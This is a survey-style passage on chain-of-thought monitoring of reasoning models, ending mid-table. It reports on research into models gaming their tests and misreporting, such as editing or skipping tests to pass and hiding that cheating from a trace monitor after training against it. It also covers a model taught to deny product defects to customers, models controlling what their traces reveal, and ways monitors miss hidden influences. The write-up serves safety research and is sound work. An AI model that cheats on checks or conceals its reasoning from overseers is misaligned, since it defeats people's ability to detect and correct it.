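In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested how much a monitor loses when reasoning moves into hidden states. They used versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in hidden states. CODI learned mainly to match the final results of written reasoning, while SIM-CoT also learned to match each hidden state to a written step. On grade-school mathematics, the version with written reasoning got 61.9% right, compared with about 56% for the two hidden-state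 versions and 25.5% for the version that answered directly.

The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint. The researchers added a sentence to the question in which the user suggests the correct answer, and counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer only when the hint was there. They didn't use wrong hints because a monitor could then detect reliance from the answer alone. At first, the hints had little effect on some models or even made them less accurate; CODI's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7%. So the researchers trained all the models further to use hints, which brought CODI's accuracy with a hint to 94.5%.

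One study compared language models that read the available text with probes that read the hidden states at the answer. The probes were the most consistent across tasks and types of reasoning. In mathematics, monitors that read written reasoning could do just as well, because the steps and the answer often didn't match. For example, one problem is to find how many days it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day. If the steps lead to 50 days but the model answers 60, the hinted number, the mismatch suggests that the model used the hint.

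The written reasoning helped less on questions about everyday knowledge, since a plausible explanation can support many different answers. The researchers translated the hidden states into text and trained monitors to read it. These monitors did about as well as the probes in mathematics but not on everyday questions. On a different dataset, monitoring held up in mathematics but got worse on everyday questions.

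Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. This is encouraging for detecting a known problem, but the models were tiny, their reasoning was short, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints. The probes also needed examples labelled by comparing answers with and without the hint, and most outside supervisors have no access to hidden states. Even a perfect probe of this kind would only detect that the hint had changed the answer to the question about the books, not whether the model had divided 1,200 pages by 20.

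## Training models to write reasoning that can be checked

Developers can also train models to write reasoning that is easier to check. But a reward for how a trace looks can improve either the reasoning or only its appearance. In the earlier example of a model with access to a file of answers, a developer could penalise the line "the file gives 47" to make the model do the counting. However, the model could also avoid the penalty by using the file without mentioning it.

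### Rewarding a monitor's approval

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied this problem at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They first measured how much a trace helps a monitor. They monitored an unnamed reasoning model, more capable than o3-mini, while OpenAI was training it on programming tasks. The model had to add features to existing code so that the code passed a set of tests. During training, it discovered that it could pass without doing the work, either by ending the run before all the tests had finished or by causing tests to be skipped.

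The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. One version read only the monitored model's actions and final output, and the other also read its trace.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught (%) | Skipped tests caught (%) | Overall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40 | 80 | 60 | 81 |
| Actions, output and trace | 93 | 97 | 95 | 77 |

The researchers could calculate these figures because a simple text search finds both tricks, so the 95% applies to crude, widespread cheating. The precision is approximate because the monitors also looked for cheating that the search didn't cover. The monitor also found subtler cases, such as placeholder code in places the tests barely covered, but nobody knows how many it missed.

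Baker and colleagues then made a monitor part of the reward while training a less capable model. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to, and they counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because of those edits. With an ordinary reward, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and did so openly. By halfway through, GPT-4o could catch almost all of the cheating from the trace alone. In the version with the monitor, the model got the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing.

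With light training, the change clearly improved the model, which wrote more genuine solutions and cheated no more than the ordinary version. With further training, it still cheated less often than the ordinary version, but at a significant rate. Its traces looked like ordinary planning, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

Four imaginary attempts at one task illustrate how this can happen. The advantages follow the GRPO formula.

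| Attempt | Tests pass | Monitor flags the trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | yes | no | 1 | +1 |
| Edits a test and says so | yes | yes | 0 | −1 |
| Edits a test without saying so | yes | no | 1 | +1 |
| Tries to fix the code and fails | no | no | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces genuine fixes and unmentioned cheating equally. On a hard task, where genuine fixes are rare, most of the reinforcement would go to the cheating.

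The monitor in this experiment read only the trace, so simple cheating could get past it much more easily. A monitor that also saw the edits might well have noticed a rewritten test. Baker and colleagues think complicated cheating would be harder to carry out without reasoning about it in the trace, but they expect more capable models to get better at doing so.

A developer could try to stop training before the concealment starts. The researchers could do this because they had a separate measure of cheating, which a developer may not have across a wide range of real tasks. They also compared the models when a monitor only rejected finished solutions, with up to 32 attempts per task. Cheating among accepted solutions began to rise about a quarter of the way through training for the model trained against the monitor. It stayed low for the ordinary model, but by the middle of training that model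 often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong training pressure to the trace, and accept drawbacks such as a slightly less capable model, which they call a monitorability tax. Their experiment complicates Ought's case for process supervision, because penalising a trace for its contents is a form of process supervision, and here it made the process harder to see.

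The idea of training a strong model to write for a weaker checker goes back to OpenAI's earlier work on prover-verifier games (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024). A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. The prover earns a reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier therefore trains against deliberate attempts to fool it, whereas GPT-4o was not updated while the programming model learned to get past it. But if "correct" refers only to the final answer, the verifier would learn to accept 34 + 20 − 7. Baker and colleagues mention these games as a possible way to reward legibility.

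### Checking claims against a chess engine

A program that checks facts can replace the monitor in some subjects. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-stage version of this, called verifiable process supervision, mainly on chess.

1. Teach the model a fixed layout by having it imitate 10,000 synthetic traces. Each trace considers three candidate moves and states, for each one, whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play would probably continue, and the player's chance of winning. It ends by naming the best move.
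2. Extract the claims from each new trace by matching text patterns, which is possible because the layout is predictable.
3. Compare each claim with the rules of chess or with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and reward the model for accurate claims as well as for a good move.

The total reward is

reward = format + quality of the move + λ × Σ wₖrₖ

where rₖ is the score from 0 to 1 for claims of type k, wₖ is the weight of that type, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts. A claim about a capture is simply right or wrong. An estimated chance of winning gets full credit if it is close to the engine's figure and loses credit steadily as the error grows.

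The weights change during training so that the model can't earn all its reward from easy claims. The training program keeps a running average μₖ of the score for each type of claim and makes that type's weight proportional to e^((1 − μₖ)/T), where T controls how strongly the weighting favours types with low scores. If a model averages 0.9 on captures and 0.4 on winning chances, and T is 0.5, captures get 27% of the weight and winning chances get 73%. Each type also has a minimum weight so that none drops out.

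The table compares models that had only learned the layout, models that were then trained with a reward for the move alone, and models trained with the full reward. A trace is consistent if the model chooses the move it gave the highest chance of winning in that trace.

| Model and training | Best move found (%) | Average error in winning chance (0 to 1) | Consistent traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
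| Qwen3-8B, layout only | 21.2 | 0.310 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, move rewarded | 53.4 | 0.452 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claims rewarded | 53.6 | 0.218 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layout only | 21.5 | 0.346 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move rewarded | 54.1 | 0.732 | 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claims rewarded | 54.5 | 0.286 | 98.5 |

Rewarding the move alone more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis worse. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama model played a move that wasn't the best by its own figures. Qwen also considered fewer different moves, 1.65 on average instead of 2.20, and sometimes listed the same move again as a separate candidate. Checking the claims fixed most of these problems without lowering accuracy, and Qwen's average rose to nearly three different moves.

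The claims were still far from reliable. With an average error of 0.218, the model could easily state a winning chance of 87% when the engine's estimate was 65%. The predicted continuations improved only slightly, probably because they require looking many moves ahead.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Here the program checked whether each written calculation gave the stated value and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

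| Training | Right answers (%) | Correct calculations (%) | Answer matches the trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| Layout, then answer rewarded | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Layout, then answer and claims rewarded | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

These checks would pass the counting trace even though two of its counts are false, because 34 + 20 − 7 equals 47 and the answer matches. The chess engine can check almost every claim in the layout, but for a word problem the program can check only the arithmetic, not whether the model has labeled the numbers correctly.

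The method also avoids the problem of learned task structure by leaving the model much less structure to learn. People decide which claims a trace must contain and in what order, so the trace is close to an explicit decomposition that the model fills in. Even if the claims are true and consistent, they may play no part in how the model chooses a move, since it could choose one immediately and then write an accurate analysis of it.

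### Checking subproblems before training on them

In mathematics, rules can sometimes supply the subproblems themselves. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, do this for differentiation, the part of calculus that finds rates of change. To differentiate sin(x²), the chain rule says to differentiate the inner part, x², which gives 2x, and multiply the result by cos(x²). So differentiating x² is a natural subproblem. A program accepts a subproblem only if it passes three checks:

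- It is easier. The expression x² contains one function and sin(x²) has one function inside another, so the nesting is less deep. (Qasim and colleagues relax this requirement for sums, whose terms can be solved independently.)
- It helps. Its solution, 2x, appears as a factor or term in the full solution, 2x cos(x²).
- It is related. One of the standard rules of calculus produces it from the larger problem.

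This procedure turned 50 hard problems into 847 training problems. The researchers used these, ordered from easy to hard, to train four small models with reinforcement learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 57.0% to 79.6% overall, and from 32% to 68% on the most deeply nested problems.

Accuracy fell when the same model was retrained with one check removed at a time. It was 62.4% without the check for easiness, 69.2% without the one for helpfulness and 73.8% without the one for relatedness. With all the checks in place and the problems in random order, accuracy was 70.2%.

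These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The "without decomposition" baseline scores 57.0%, exactly the same as the untrained model, so the 22.6-point gain seems to include any improvement that ordinary training on the hard problems would have produced. The test set also has only 20 problems at each level. A single pass can only give multiples of 5%, so figures such as 32% and 68% are presumably averages over several attempts.

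The checks may be more useful for testing decompositions that models write. When a language model proposed the subproblems, 21.6% failed at least one check. Of the proposed subproblems, 11.3% didn't help, 8.7% weren't properly related, and 5.8% weren't easier. These failures were in a subject with unusually clear rules, and a model might do worse at splitting up a literature review.

All three checks examine one subproblem at a time, so none tests whether the subproblems together are enough to solve the problem. In the counting problem, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5 would each pass every check, but using only those two parts still gives the wrong answer, 53. In calculus, the rule specifies what else is needed, but subjects without such rules lack this safeguard.

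The verified structure is also in the training problems, not in the traces. Qasim and colleagues tried additional rewards for naming the right rule, using the solutions of subproblems and getting intermediate steps right, but these raised accuracy by only about one point. A reward for the answer and its format does not require the model to solve a new problem through the subproblems it trained on. After training, the model's most common error was leaving out the factor from the inner function (8 of 21 mistakes).

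### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Rules and engines cover few subjects, and a developer often can't say in advance what a monitor will need to look for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it, whatever the output is. The model being trained calculates the score, without labels or a monitor.

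For each prompt x, the model writes n traces with an output after each. The reward for trace zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

reward = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))], summed over k = 1 to n

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own trace with how likely it is after a typical trace for the same prompt. Averaged over many attempts, the difference estimates the mutual information between trace and output, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other.

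Suppose one of two attempts at the counting question subtracts the overlap, and the model then answers 47 with a probability of 0.9. The other attempt stops at 53, and the probability of 47 is then only 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the trace that led to 47 gets a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. The reward would be zero if both traces led to 47 with the same probability, whether they were too vague to affect the answer or both perfectly clear. The reward depends on differences between attempts, which are easier to find in a page of code than in a single number.

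Two further rules address ways this could go wrong. A model could raise the average by making its most informative traces even more informative, so the researchers cap the rewards within each group, usually so that the top quarter of traces all get the same reward. A model could also invent a private code in which a harmless phrase signals a particular output, so they limit how far the model's outputs after a given trace can move from those of the original model. This discourages changes to what a trace leads to but leaves the model free to write different traces.

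Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become less useful. One was a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify cheating.

| Version | Cheating (% of attempts) | Genuine solutions (% of attempts) | Cheating caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
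| Retrained, no limit on outputs | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Retrained, with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the limit, the share of all attempts in which the model cheated without the monitor catching it fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. A further experiment indicated that the model had moved towards traces that already led to correct code, and hadn't learned to write better code from the same trace. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

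In another test, the researchers used synthetic documents to teach GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects from customers and to expect a monitor. The model then denied defects in 55.6% of the conversations that involved one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After retraining, the model denied defects in 24.5% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Without the limit on outputs, the denials stopped. The limit probably reduced the improvement by keeping the model close to a dishonest starting point.

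The third test used traces shortened by a length penalty. A language model rated their legibility and coverage, as in Emmons and colleagues' method. On graduate-level science questions, the penalty had lowered the combined rating from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Retraining recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

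The method also helped somewhat with a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy improved on all three, by 3 to 11 points. But there is only weak evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces. On moral judgements with a biasing cue, the share of traces with at least one consequential passage rose from 24% to 32%, well within the margin of error, while the traces more than doubled in length.

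Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested controlled cases and that the gains may not extend to monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger models. It is also unclear whether the gains would persist after more training, especially if that training again favoured evading a monitor.

### Facts, impressions and omissions

One explanation for these results is that a reward works when it depends on facts outside the trace, but not when it depends on a reader's impression. How convincing an analysis sounds doesn't affect a chess engine's evaluation, but it can affect a monitor's, since the monitor's evaluation is based only on the text. This fits the contrast between the chess models and the programming model that learned to conceal its cheating.

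The explanation needs amending, though, because an ordinary reward for the answer also depends on an outside fact, yet it made the chess traces less consistent. The fact has to concern the claims in the trace and not just the result, and the model must not be able to change it. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, passing the tests was meant to be an outside fact, but the model could edit the tests.

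Rewarding a trace for how it looks is not always a problem. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward depends only on a trace's appearance, but it measured exactly what the developer wanted, which was a trace in one language. Problems arise when appearance is used as a proxy for something else, such as when an innocent-looking trace is taken as a sign of honest work.

How a reward treats omissions may matter more. The monitor penalised traces that mentioned cheating, so a model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning it. The chess layout requires a winning chance for every candidate move, so a program can detect a missing one. Anwar and colleagues' reward gives credit for information that distinguishes one output from another, so a trace that omits it earns less. That reward depends on neither outside facts nor an outside reader, so the simple explanation can't account for its success. The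 rewards for causal importance and sufficiency that Yu and colleagues tried also made vague traces earn less, though they didn't make the steps true.

Even rewarding a model when the monitor's verdict matches an outside fact may not work. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reward brought only limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict gives the model little guidance on how to change its trace.

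None of these experiments changed only the type of reward. They also differ in model, task and amount of training. In the one experiment that tracked concealment from the start, it appeared only after a good deal of training. Training the same model for the same time with each reward, while measuring cheating separately, could clarify how much the type of reward matters.

### What developers let graders see

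Most of these methods reward the trace in some way, which OpenAI has generally tried to avoid since o1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as central to the company's safety cases. If training has taught a model to write traces that look innocent, those traces would be poor evidence in a safety case.

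A grader here is a language model that scores the record of an attempt. The score affects the reward, so what the grader can see matters. If the record includes the trace, the grader may mark a model down for admitting something there, even if nobody told the grader to.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed traces to graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures. In the largest case, a technical error exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its capabilities, to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples but was concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed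 the traces of Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

In that post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect whether graders had seen traces, scanned its past training runs and found that they had in some of them. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, possibly during only part of its training.

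OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably didn't have substantial effects. Seeing the trace made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the same monitorability score. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded traces, usually on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured didn't change.

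Redwood Research mostly agreed, but described a case that this evidence would not reveal. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the score only for those. They would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in a million. The average score would barely move and general monitorability would stay the same, but the model could still learn not to mention the subject. Frontier training runs are so large that even this small fraction might amount to more training than most published experiments use. Redwood's reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed something of this kind.

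Errors as large as Anthropic's 8% should be easy to find. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% contained a trace, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 4,000, assuming the examples were independent. If only 0.01% did, a reader would find none 99% of the time. Redwood also suggests changing the trace while leaving the rest of the record alone, then checking whether the score changes by more than its normal variation. A developer can automate this test and run it on many more examples.

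Training can affect a model's traces even when graders don't see them. A model uses the same parameters to write its trace and its answer, so training that discourages a statement in answers can also make it rarer in traces. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on a habit of leaving things out. Redwood thinks both effects could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental trace grading at OpenAI. It also suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because of pressure from training on their outputs rather than accidental trace grading.

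OpenAI also reports that, in its own models, reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI describes this ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Repeated measurements could reveal a broad decline early enough to change the training, but they could miss the loss of one rare kind of admission.

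## Whether chain-of-thought monitoring can replace explicit decomposition

A designer who splits up a task in advance decides what a supervisor can inspect, whereas someone monitoring a chain of thought has only what the model writes. Monitoring is easier because the developer can train the model end to end and let the task structure emerge from training. If supervisors could learn as much from monitoring as from an explicit decomposition, there would be little reason to design the decomposition.

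### The case for monitoring alone

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring might work. The first, necessity, is that a model needs to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, because a long calculation has to pass through the text. The second, propensity, is that a model may still tend to write down its reasoning on easier tasks. Korbak and colleagues trust necessity more, since a change in training could remove a tendency.

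Monitoring looks most promising for the tasks that are hardest to decompose. A person can list the parts of a counting problem in advance, but probably not those of a new proof or a month of programming. A model that can't do such a task without writing out its reasoning will leave some record of how it did it. Nobody has to design a workflow, and the model keeps the performance that end-to-end training gave it.

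A monitor can also detect problems that nobody planned to check for. In the OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues, for instance, a monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the trace. OpenAI has also said that its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

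Korbak and colleagues describe chain-of-thought monitoring as imperfect and recommend it alongside other safety methods, rather than as a replacement. If a model must write out its reasoning to do a hard task, some of that reasoning will be in the text, but the part a supervisor needs could be missing. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. As people trust AI systems with more important tasks, a harmful action might take little thought.

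### Testing what a monitor can infer

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests that the company uses to measure monitorability, which come from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues (2025). One model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes something in the task, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer.
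- A process test uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test uses a property of the output that the researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Guan and colleagues reported averages of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in their tests.

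Process tests come closest to measuring whether a reader can recover learned task structure. In a process test on the counting problem, a monitor might have to say whether the model used inclusion-exclusion. It could correctly answer yes for the trace with the calculation 34 + 20 − 7, even though two of the counts are false, because naming a method is easier than checking how the model applied it. A knowledgeable monitor could also guess the method from the problem alone, since few others would work. Comparing its score with that of a monitor that can't see the trace helps to detect such guessing.

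Process tests also need tasks whose possible solutions people already know. A supervisor of new research wouldn't know the possible solutions in advance, so they couldn't score the monitor's account of the steps.

### Influences that nobody asked the model to hide

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) argue that most tests of monitoring use the wrong kind of influence. In these tests, the prompt typically tells the model to do something and hide it, or gives it a reason to. The instruction is a prominent part of the task, so the model tends to mention it in its trace. In ordinary use, an irrelevant detail can affect an answer without anyone drawing attention to it.

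The researchers compared implicit and explicit versions of the same task, with the same information in both. For example, a user might ask a model to choose between two flights. In the implicit version, the user mentions in passing that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on this information and hide that it did so. The researchers kept the cases where the model's behaviour shifted, and asked a monitor based on GPT-5 whether the information had influenced the model.

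The experiments tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on four kinds of task. The table gives the share of shifts in which the monitor detected the influence.

| Task | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) | Implicit, with developer guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62 | 16 | 5 |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68 | 57 | 25 |
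| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | 60 | about 19 | not tested |
| Choosing a programming library | 94 | 93 | 57 |

In the multiple-choice task, the implicit influence was that the correct answers in the worked examples all appeared in the same position. The monitor detected this in 75% of cases for Grok 3 Mini but only 5% for the other six models.

The monitor's task was easier than most real monitoring because the researchers specified exactly which detail to look for. A supervisor reading a model's hiring recommendation wouldn't know whether to look for the influence of the candidate's hobbies, the order of the applications or something in the job advertisement. The monitor received only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, since Anthropic doesn't release the raw traces, so some of the influences it missed may have been in the raw traces but left out of the summaries.

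The last column shows the results after the researchers added the sort of instruction a developer might use to reduce bias. For everyday choices, the instruction was to base the analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. The detail still changed the model's choice almost as often, but the bias showed up less often in the explanation, and the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%. In the rating task, some of the drop in detection came from traces that discussed the detail and then dismissed it.

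Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested whether monitoring improves when the model has to reason about the detail. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. In a shortened example, one company operates the airline, another handles its luggage, and regulators fined the luggage company for withholding overtime pay. On the everyday choices they could adapt this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%.

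This supports Korbak and colleagues' confidence in monitoring when a task requires written reasoning, but the monitor still missed about half of the shifts. In earlier work, models never used a hint without acknowledging it when using it required multi-step arithmetic. Stronger models also needed longer chains before they had to write anything down. Six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen, and a future model might need more.

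### When the model needs to reason

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these failures happen only because the model could have answered without its trace, using problems that a model could not solve without reasoning.

They point out that a model can need its reasoning for the task without needing it for the influence a monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels of necessity. For example, a model might review forty studies of iron supplements for a user who has said they hope the supplements work.

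- At level 0, the model may already know its answer, and the trace could be a justification written afterwards.
- At level 1, the model needs the trace to combine the forty results, but the user's hope could tip the verdict separately at the end.
- At level 2, the hope acts through the written reasoning, for instance by making the model slightly more generous to every favourable study.
- At level 3, the model has to spend several consecutive steps mainly on the hope itself, such as working out from scattered remarks what the user wants.

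In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records with 22 attributes, and the researchers removed one attribute at a time. The records listed ten possible conditions. For each case, they compared how often the model gave the right diagnosis with and without the attribute, using 1,000 traces at a time. They then calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

where p₁ is the share of right answers with the attribute and p₀ the share without it. If the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. So the patient's sex must have contributed to at least one in five of the right answers. If the traces say so in only 2% of right answers, the monitorability score is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. The maximum score is 1.

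The researchers included only cases where the attribute made a difference of more than 8 points and the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. The model therefore couldn't have known the diagnosis and justified it afterwards.

On this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of right answers on average, and the attribute "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either as a reason. In a separate test with 48 possible diagnoses, the traces also mostly omitted the influence of sex and age.

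Bürger and colleagues tested whether the attribute influenced the answer separately from the reasoning. They took traces written without the attribute and found the earliest point at which the model had settled on an answer. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed, and measured how much the answer changed. This change was only about 7% of the attribute's total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, at level 2, presumably by affecting which lines of reasoning the model followed, but a reader still couldn't see it.

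These were ordinary medical judgements, in which a patient's sex can be legitimate evidence, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. The method also gives a rate over many traces and can't identify which individual answers depended on the attribute. Still, the result rules out the simple claim that a monitor can detect what matters whenever a model has to reason. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the model needs enough steps. The scattered facts in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment seem to fit this level, so the 51% detection rate suggests that this condition may be hard to meet.

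### GPT-6 Astra

A model's need for written reasoning also changes as it becomes more capable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths, as did monitors that also read the actions and outputs. Monitors that read only the actions and outputs did better with Astra, though part of this improvement came from flaws in the tests.

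Most of the decline came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. But on one set of health questions, a cue shifted Astra's answers, and the reasons in even its longer traces appeared unrelated to the cue. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found the same pattern with passing remarks.

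The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition mathematics problem that would take a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the estimate is roughly right, many problems that used to require visible reasoning no longer do.

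Astra was also better at controlling what its chain of thought contained. In AISI's tests, it followed instructions about this 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI could generally understand Astra's compressed reasoning, though it found more unclear phrases. AISI didn't test whether Astra would use its control to mislead a monitor. OpenAI is still investigating what caused the increase in control, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't explain it.

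OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend, "the primary lever" for preventing harm, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. As evidence of better alignment, it reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

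If later models become harder to monitor at a similar rate, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that models are aligned, but it doesn't give the limit. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already concluded that monitoring couldn't support a robust safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, without significant advances. One requirement was a way to measure what dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. AISI's test measures what models can do without it in mathematics, and the result makes monitoring a weaker basis for a safety case.

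### Faithful traces and successful monitors

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties: whether anyone can see the reasoning, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, whether a monitor can detect a given behaviour from it, and whether researchers can find a compact mechanism inside the model that causes the behaviour. They argue that evidence for one doesn't establish another, so a monitor's success or failure doesn't establish whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal computation.

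In the researchers' main case study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. They found a direction in the model's internal states associated with identifying a flaw. Neutralising it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference was borderline statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the stated reasoning step affected the answer.

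Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. They were given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but matched only 42% of the human labels. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three reasoning models, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human labels much more often.

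In one case, the model's reasoning included the mistaken claim that a null character (a marker for the end of a piece of text) in the middle of a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was based on the fact that the function that measures the string stops at the null character. But the functions that copy the string stop there too, so nothing overflows. All three judges missed the error, even though the reasoning was visible and in plain language. An explicit decomposition could have made the behaviour of the copying functions a separate question, which a checker could answer from the documentation.

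In Li and colleagues' other case study, by contrast, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internal states also found no compact mechanism for the effect. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the trace had helped, or that it was faithful. Li and colleagues want researchers to list every link that a claim about oversight depends on, and label each one supported, unsupported or assumed.

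Davies and Bearman propose a similar discipline for developers. They argue that monitoring depends on five conditions, and recommend publishing a measure for each.

| Condition | One way it can fail | What developers should provide |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Reasoning moves into hidden states | Access to raw traces and design details for qualified outsiders |
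| It is in readable human language | Private or compressed language | A legibility score |
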